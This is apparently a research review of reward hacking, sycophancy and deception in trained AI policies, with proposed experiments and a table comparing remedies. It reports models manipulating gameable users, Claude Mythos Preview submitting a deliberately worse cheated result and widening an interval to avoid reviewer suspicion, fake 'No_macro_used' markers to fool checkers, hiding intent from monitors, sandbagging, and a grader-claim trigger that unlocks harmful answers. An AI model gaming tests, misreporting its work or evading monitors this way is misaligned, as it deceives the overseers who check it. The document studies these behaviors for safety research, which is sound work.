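In one of these, the only sign that a user was gameable was their favorite color. A gameable user might have a red stethoscope cover, and another user a blue stress ball. The model learned to target gameable users faster than it had when they were described as gullible. You can't tell how someone will take advice from their liking for red, so here the policy must have learned a link between the color and the score. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it takes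 longer to come across the harmful replies that earn reward.

The color experiment shows that a policy can target people without representing their gullibility, but the policy in the main experiment may still have represented it. The best evidence that it might use more than fixed cues comes from a version in which both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

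Those rates would be far too indiscriminate if gameable users were rare. At 2% of the population, their share of the harmful conversations would be

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.75}{0.02\times 0.75 + 0.98\times 0.20}\approx 7\%,$$

and the other 93% would mostly earn bad ratings. Training would then push the policy to wait for clearer signs or to behave well with everyone. The precise targeting at 2% probably owed a lot to profiles that announced who was who.

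Inferring from a conversation what kind of person the user is comes closer to modeling beliefs than reading a color does. But the policy may only be sorting users into two groups and replying to each in a different style. The therapy environment doesn't require it to predict what a user will *conclude*, since gameable users already want encouragement when they arrive. The booking environment does involve false beliefs, but all its users are equally uninformed, so the policy has no reason to treat them differently.

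The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before it replied, and compared its reasoning when they gave the same user different character traits. The reasoning changed with the traits and often included plans to manipulate the user, which the model almost always justified as being for the user's own good. If the reasoning reflects what produced the reply, the model was representing the user. However, training had not included private reasoning, and the researchers found that the model reliably justified whatever behavior the reward had reinforced, sometimes by misreading the user's message. The reasoning would therefore look much the same if the model had learned a habit and was adding an explanation afterward.

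No real people took part, and the researchers describe some details as unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The results show what models can learn from this kind of training if some users give such feedback. The researchers found similar harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### A result too accurate to submit

Much better evidence of a belief model comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic had a smaller Claude model search 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of deliberate underperformance, and researchers read the twenty most suspicious passages. In one, Mythos Preview had chosen a worse result on purpose.

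The task was to train a predictive model and submit predictions for a test set. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, and it built unfairly accurate predictors from them. Its three final candidates had mean squared errors of about 0, 0.89 and 3.71 (lower is better). The score was pass or fail, and even the worst candidate passed easily.

In its reasoning, the model wrote that the error would appear in the stored metadata, that an error near zero "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and that a human reviewer might flag it as cheating. After reversing its decision several times, it submitted the candidate with an error of 0.89.

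A grader model can't explain this choice. The estimated score $\hat R$ is the same for all three candidates, so a policy that only maximized the score would have no reason to reject the most accurate one. The reasoning instead contains the parts of a belief model: what a reviewer could see (the error in the metadata), what they would conclude from it (that the model had cheated), and a choice of output to prevent that conclusion. Højmark and colleagues list the case as an example of a model reasoning about its grader, but the equal estimated scores make it better evidence of a model reasoning about a person.

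This is still a single transcript. The written reasoning may not have caused the choice, and Anthropic doesn't report resampling the transcript with the thought about human review removed. Anthropic also points out that the model had read a comment in the scoring code that called using this exploit an interesting capability to observe. The model took the comment as a sign that cheating might be permissible, but the comment was also a good reason to expect that somebody would look.

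A habit of avoiding errors near zero, perhaps learned from monitors that penalized implausibly good results, could explain why the model chose a worse candidate. But it explains less well why the model's reasoning compared how three candidates would look to a reviewer. The model also didn't choose the safest option, the error of 3.71, which it called "definitely reasonable". It seems to have weighed how suspicious the result would look against how impressive it would be, and both depend on a reader's opinion. Yet Anthropic could read this reasoning, so the model evidently didn't account for a reviewer who would read it.

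An earlier version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to access certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak and deliberately widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

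Anthropic also looked at the model's activations in this case and found nothing suspicious when the model wrote the search, which suggests a real accident. When it chose the interval, features associated with avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and one verbal description of its activations read "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". The activations support the written reasoning with a different kind of evidence, but the two aren't independent, because such features may respond to the words the model is writing. Monitoring found clear cases of such cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none from the final version of the model.

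In another training episode, the model had to complete a task without macros, used them anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. A person who read on would find the macros, so the line could fool only a program that searches for such a marker, or a very hasty reader. Descriptions of the activations mentioned "potential checkers" and how the grader probably worked. The target here seems to have been a machine, whereas the widened interval would reassure someone judging whether a number is plausible. The tasks differed in too many ways to show that the model adapts its deception to its audience, and Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about the grader affected the script.

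### Changing only what the evaluator knows

A decisive experiment would change only what an evaluator knows, keeping the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule fixed. Wen and colleagues' policy received no information about its evaluators, so it couldn't have adapted to them. Williams and colleagues varied how users would react, but a policy can learn those reactions from scores alone.

Suppose a frozen coding agent has finished a job but left two faults, one in the login page and one in the payment page. Each fault appears in a separate log. A reviewer will read the agent's report and accept or reject the work, and acceptance is the score in every condition. In half the runs, the prompt states that the reviewer has read the login log but not the payment log. In the other half, it states the reverse, using the same words in a different order.

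The experimenter counts how often the report leaves out or denies each fault and calculates

$$D = P(\text{conceal}\mid\text{reviewer doesn't know}) - P(\text{conceal}\mid\text{reviewer knows}).$$

A policy that conceals faults out of habit has a $D$ of about zero, and so does one whose grader model includes only the fact that reports without faults score well. A policy that uses a belief model to deceive has a positive $D$, because it admits the faults the reviewer has already seen and hides the rest. If it conceals 70% of the faults the reviewer doesn't know about and 30% of the others, $D$ is 40 percentage points. An honest agent that models its reader may well have a negative $D$, since it can skip what the reviewer knows and focus on what they don't. The sign of $D$ therefore distinguishes deception from ordinary consideration for a reader.

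A policy could still have learned a rule such as "mention whatever the reviewer has read". The agent should therefore have to infer what the reviewer knows, as in the earlier example of the extra skipped test. Here the reviewer could read the login log the day before or the day after the fault appears. The reviewer has read the same log in both versions but knows about the fault only in the second.

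A side task can check that the agent understands the prompt's description of the reviewer, as in the audience test for factual agreement. Contrastive documents could replace the prompt for models that identify it as a possible trap.

In the next step, the experimenter recruits real reviewers who have each read one of the two logs, and gives each a report written either for someone with their knowledge or for someone with the opposite knowledge. If the tailoring works, reviewers should wrongly accept the matched reports more often. With 200 people in each group and acceptance rates of, say, 60% and 45%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing people's errors before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, can't reveal tailoring, because a habit that fools everyone equally would also increase errors, for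 matched and mismatched reports alike.

If $D$ is positive, a second run can use automatic tests to decide the score and let the agent know this, while the reviewer still reads the report. An agent that pursues the score would then stop tailoring its report to the reviewer, as in the example of the skipped tests. If the agent kept tailoring it, the result would resemble the Mythos Preview case, in which the score was already safe.

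That case also suggests an experiment that would take fewer resources. Researchers could give a frozen copy of the model the same task and the same three candidates, and tell it each time that a person will review the stored record. In half the runs the record would contain the exact error, and in the other half only "pass". A model that avoids near-perfect results out of habit would submit the worse candidate either way, but one that predicts what the reviewer will conclude would have no reason to submit it when the reviewer can't see the error.

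## How further training changes each kind of behavior

The experiments described so far keep the policy's weights frozen, but developers continue training their models, which can change the mechanism behind a behavior. For example, a policy that habitually edits tests might develop a model of the grader, and penalizing those edits might teach it which ones the grader detects.

### From gaming one score to other misconduct

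*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to observe this kind of growth. The researchers rewarded a model for a series of increasingly serious exploits, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had never practiced editing. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. The step from sycophancy to reward editing can therefore happen, though it was rare. It doesn't require a grader model, because a habit of changing whatever record measures the work would explain edits to both the checklist and the reward code.

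MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They trained models in exploitable coding environments. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models that learned to exploit them also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to others *emergent misalignment*.

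Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B using 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The prompt hinted that the model could hack the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or ending the program before any check ran. Misalignment rose only in the training runs where the model learned to hack. In one evaluation, the model plays a trading assistant whose program will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can frame someone by inventing a violation.

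Neither a habit of cheating on tests nor a model of the test grader explains well why an AI would frame a colleague, since doing so doesn't help it pass a unit test. The usual explanation is that text on the internet presumably associates reward hacking with untrustworthy AI, so strengthening one strengthens the other. Jose and Stastny tested whether associations can influence the outcome by training a model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. After this model learned to hack, it gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect without the documents.

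Learning to hack can also strengthen a grader model. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit tests followed the grader's coding style preferences far more than the original model did. The same kind of training therefore seems able to produce both a stronger orientation toward graders and misconduct that no grader rewards. Neither result shows that training strengthens a belief model. Researchers could test for this by measuring, before and after training, how much more often the model conceals faults its reviewer doesn't know about than faults the reviewer knows about.

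Training a model to game tests can also make it more sycophantic, and vice versa. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to exploit a reward model while evading a detector. Training it only on coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The policy could have learned to look for what the grader overrates, or it could have only become less careful about being right. Both increases are measured against the model before any reinforcement learning, so ordinary training on the same tasks might account for part of them.

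### A trained character meets a hackable grader

Companies also train models to have a consistent character, usually described in a document such as a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such a character persists when later training rewards acting against it. They taught OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. To do this, they used invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then trained the model in coding environments that rewarded hacking.

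On tasks that can be passed only by cheating, further training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate from 3% to 38%. Models with a trained character also learned to hack. One version reached 52%, and another, whose constitution explained the reasons for its rules, reached 13%. The researchers judged this gap to be within the variation between repeated runs. The prompt told the models to stop and report any flawed test.

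The character held up better on short writing tasks that announce an exploitable scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. On these, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for following the constitution throughout the hacking training, using single questions that made up about a quarter of the training text. This didn't reduce cheating on code, but it kept hacking on the writing tasks at 24% to 26%, compared with 37% when they mixed in ordinary chat. Each reward seems to have shaped behavior mostly in situations like those where the model received it, as one would expect if the rewards formed habits.

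The spread to other misconduct was much weaker here than in Llama. Flagrant misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training. Lying under pressure rose from 18.6% to 29.4% in one version after the hacking training, but it also rose to 25.2% after training on coding tasks with tests the model couldn't tamper with. So more than half of the rise may be unrelated to hacking, although the comparison uses very few runs.

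On tasks from real software projects, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of gpt-oss-20b's. The character-trained models were mostly hacking on different tasks, where hacks are harder to spot. On the 70 tasks where every model hacked, the monitors caught each model's hacks about equally often, so there is no sign that the character-trained models hid the same hacks better.

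### When a user claims to be the grader

In a further experiment directly relevant to grader models, Khursheed and colleagues used the original gpt-oss-20b, without character training. Some harmful requests began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be John, a grader on the model's training run who gives low scores to hedging and wants to keep the conversation secret. Training rewarded full answers to harmful requests with this opening and penalized full answers to those without it.

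Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without the opening. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the opening and under 1% without it. In 94% of the harmful cases, the model in its reasoning cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22%, it noted that the conversation might be a test.

The model may comply because of who is asking, or out of a habit triggered by the opening. Either would produce the same 96%, because the opening was a perfect signal of when harmful answers earned reward. The harmful behavior carried over to a paraphrase without the original trigger words, so the model had learned more than a particular string of words. But it also carried over, to a lesser extent, to openings in which the user said they were *not* John and *not* a grader. A model that complied only because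 it believed it was talking to its grader should have refused those requests.

The model's reasoning isn't decisive evidence either. No judge scored it, but each update strengthened whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer, and mentioning John's preference is an obvious way to get from this prompt to compliance. The experiment was also a single training run. Most likely, the model used the meaning of the claim but also reacted to the general look of the paragraph.

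Changing what John wants would help show whether the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader or on a habit triggered by a paragraph about graders. If John said that he gives low scores to anything risky, a model acting on its beliefs should refuse, while a model acting on habit would still produce the harmful answer. A version in which the user's cousin, who has no role in training, asks for full answers would show whether being a grader matters at all. Neither version would test for a belief model, because John states what he wants and the policy doesn't need to predict what he will conclude.

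### Repairing the grader

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw the policy exploited, which works well for habits if developers do it early. When Khursheed and colleagues restored the original test files before grading, so that editing them was useless, the two character-trained models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of the impossible programming problems after training, compared with 52% and 13% in the hackable environments. When Jose and Stastny patched the flaws in their environment, the resulting models didn't become more misaligned.

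Those models had never learned the exploit, however. It is harder to verify that training has removed a habit a model already has. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o becomes broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code without warning the user. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and the problem seemed to disappear, with misaligned answers on standard questions below 0.4%. But when insecure code made up a fifth of the mix and the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task, the rate was 22.3%.

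Clean training *afterward* removed more of the misalignment, but not all of it. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of the standard questions and 0.41% of those in the coding format. These experiments trained the model on example answers, not with a hackable grader. Still, a developer who repairs a grader halfway through training should test the model in settings like those it was trained in before the repair.

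Reward models are harder to repair than test files because nobody has a list of their flaws. Beigi and colleagues retrained a reward model on exploits that their attacking policy had found, then used the retrained model to train Llama-3.1-8B. Gaming of code tests fell from 56.9% to 32.3%, but it had been only 3.8% before reinforcement learning. The new policy evidently found other flaws, or milder forms of the old ones. A policy that models its grader well should be especially quick to do this.

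### Penalizing what a monitor catches

Developers can also leave the grader as it is and add a detector that takes reward away from suspicious answers. Beigi and colleagues trained such a detector on the reward model's internal activations. It estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine, and the policy then receives

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the detector's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first value keeps about 79% of its reward, and one at the second keeps about 4%.

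This did better than retraining the reward model. Test gaming fell to 18.4%, and sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the model's 34.1% before reinforcement learning. But a detector trained on sycophancy was barely better than chance at recognizing exploits in code, so developers would need examples of each kind of behavior.

As noted earlier, a penalty can train an agent to conceal its cheating, and the same applies here. Suppose that skipping a test earns 1 point, or 0 if the detector flags it. The detector flags 90% of plain skips but only 10% of skips that the agent presents as routine restructuring. Plain skips then average 0.1 points and disguised ones 0.9, while an honest attempt that succeeds half the time averages 0.5. Training would replace the plain skips with disguised ones.

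Training has had a similar effect on written reasoning. In 2025 work cited by Khursheed and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor catches far more hacking by coding agents when it can read their reasoning. When the researchers trained models to satisfy the monitor, the models learned to hide their intent.

Højmark and colleagues worry that a penalty only teaches a reward-seeker what earns reward in each setting. They cite preliminary support from Schoen and others (2025), who trained models against covert misbehavior and found that the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This could be because a more aware model learns where misbehavior is checked, while a less aware one learns not to misbehave. But the finding doesn't prove this, since awareness may go along with other differences between models or tasks.

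The same team found that OpenAI's o4-mini began to do badly on purpose on one set of questions when it had further capability training after the training against misbehavior. The number of samples in which it did so rose from 0 to 14 out of 600. In many of these, the model had reasoned about how the evaluation worked and concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The team left this analysis out of its published paper because they hadn't validated it as thoroughly as they wanted. If this interpretation is right, the model misbehaved because it was eager to satisfy a grader it had misunderstood, and penalizing misbehavior would mostly teach it to guess better what the grader wants.

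### Permitting the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions without changing the grader or the hack. During training, the prompt requests or permits the unwanted behavior, and developers remove that text before deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B to imitate solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts made the model hack less on ordinary prompts and solve more problems correctly. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

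One explanation is that the instruction leaves less to learn. In a simplified model where the policy either hacks or doesn't, and hacks with probability $p$, imitating a hack raises the log-odds of hacking by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{d \ln p}{d \ln\frac{p}{1-p}} = 1-p.$$

If the model would hack 2% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it, the push toward hacking is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests.

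This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the prompts made the untrained Qwen model hack, and they still worked on it. The model may instead have learned to hack only when the prompt permits it, in which case inoculation ties the habit to a cue without erasing it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two other Qwen models, which hacked nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it.

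The cue has to be specific to reduce sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which it praised a user whose arithmetic was always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced later praise without reducing agreement, which supports the earlier evidence that agreement and praise are separate behaviors.

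All of those experiments used imitation. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning and told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". It learned to hack but scored about as well on their misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. Hacking alone therefore isn't enough to cause other misconduct, and what the model takes the hacking to mean seems to matter. MacDiarmid's group likewise found inoculation the most reliable remedy it tried. However, a replication by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

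The main known failure is that the behavior comes back. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but telling them they were evil easily made them misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be as truthful as possible, could have this effect.

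In the most extreme case, models learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, under the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Without that instruction, most of these inoculated models gave Hitler as their name in 1% of answers or fewer, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, they did so almost every time. Many also did so when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character. As with the openings that denied being John, the wording of the cue mattered at least as much as its meaning.

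Training a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions and trained it to do so. When they later repeated that instruction with unrelated questions, about 12% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with about 22% if it had trained on another model's. Instructions that meant the opposite had no effect on the model that had trained on its own answers. But the improvement wasn't consistent across models.

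It is unclear how inoculation affects a policy's model of its grader. The grader still rewards the hack, so the policy can still learn what graders reward and use that whenever a task looks graded. Contrastive documents could test this by comparing how strongly reward-hacking models trained with and without inoculation favor the grader.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) goes further by trying to use the policy's knowledge of its graders. It labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so the model can learn how behavior should differ under weak and strong evaluation. Developers could then ask for the behavior that fits a stronger evaluation than any they had used. The experiments so far are small proofs of concept. The method also seems to depend on the label, which a policy could ignore if it trusted its own guess about the grader more.

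### Which remedies reach which mechanism

Few of these experiments established which mechanism caused the behavior before applying the remedy, so "tested" in the table means that researchers tried the remedy on behavior that the mechanism plausibly produces. The last row covers the proposal to credit an evaluator's approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. Many remedies for sycophancy also make a model ignore users and sources who are right, a drawback not shown in the table.

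| Remedy | Trained habit | Grader model | Belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the grader | Prevents habits that rely on the repaired flaw; old habits can return in familiar settings (tested) | Doesn't reach it: the policy can look for the next flaw (untested) | Doesn't reach it while the score still depends on what an evaluator believes (untested) |
| Penalize detected cases | Reduces the forms that the detector catches (tested) | May only change what the policy thinks graders check (partly tested) | May teach the policy what reviewers overlook (untested) |
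| Permit the hack during training | Suppresses the habit by default; similar prompts can bring it back (tested) | Probably doesn't reach it, because the hack still earns reward (untested) | Unknown (untested) |
| Train a character | Doesn't prevent hacking where it earns reward, but reduces it in unlike tasks (tested) | Unknown (untested) | Unknown (untested) |
| Correct for evaluators' false beliefs | Removes the reward for misleading outputs if developers know those beliefs (simulations only) | Same effect in principle (untested) | Removes the payoff from false beliefs that developers know about, but not from others (untested) |
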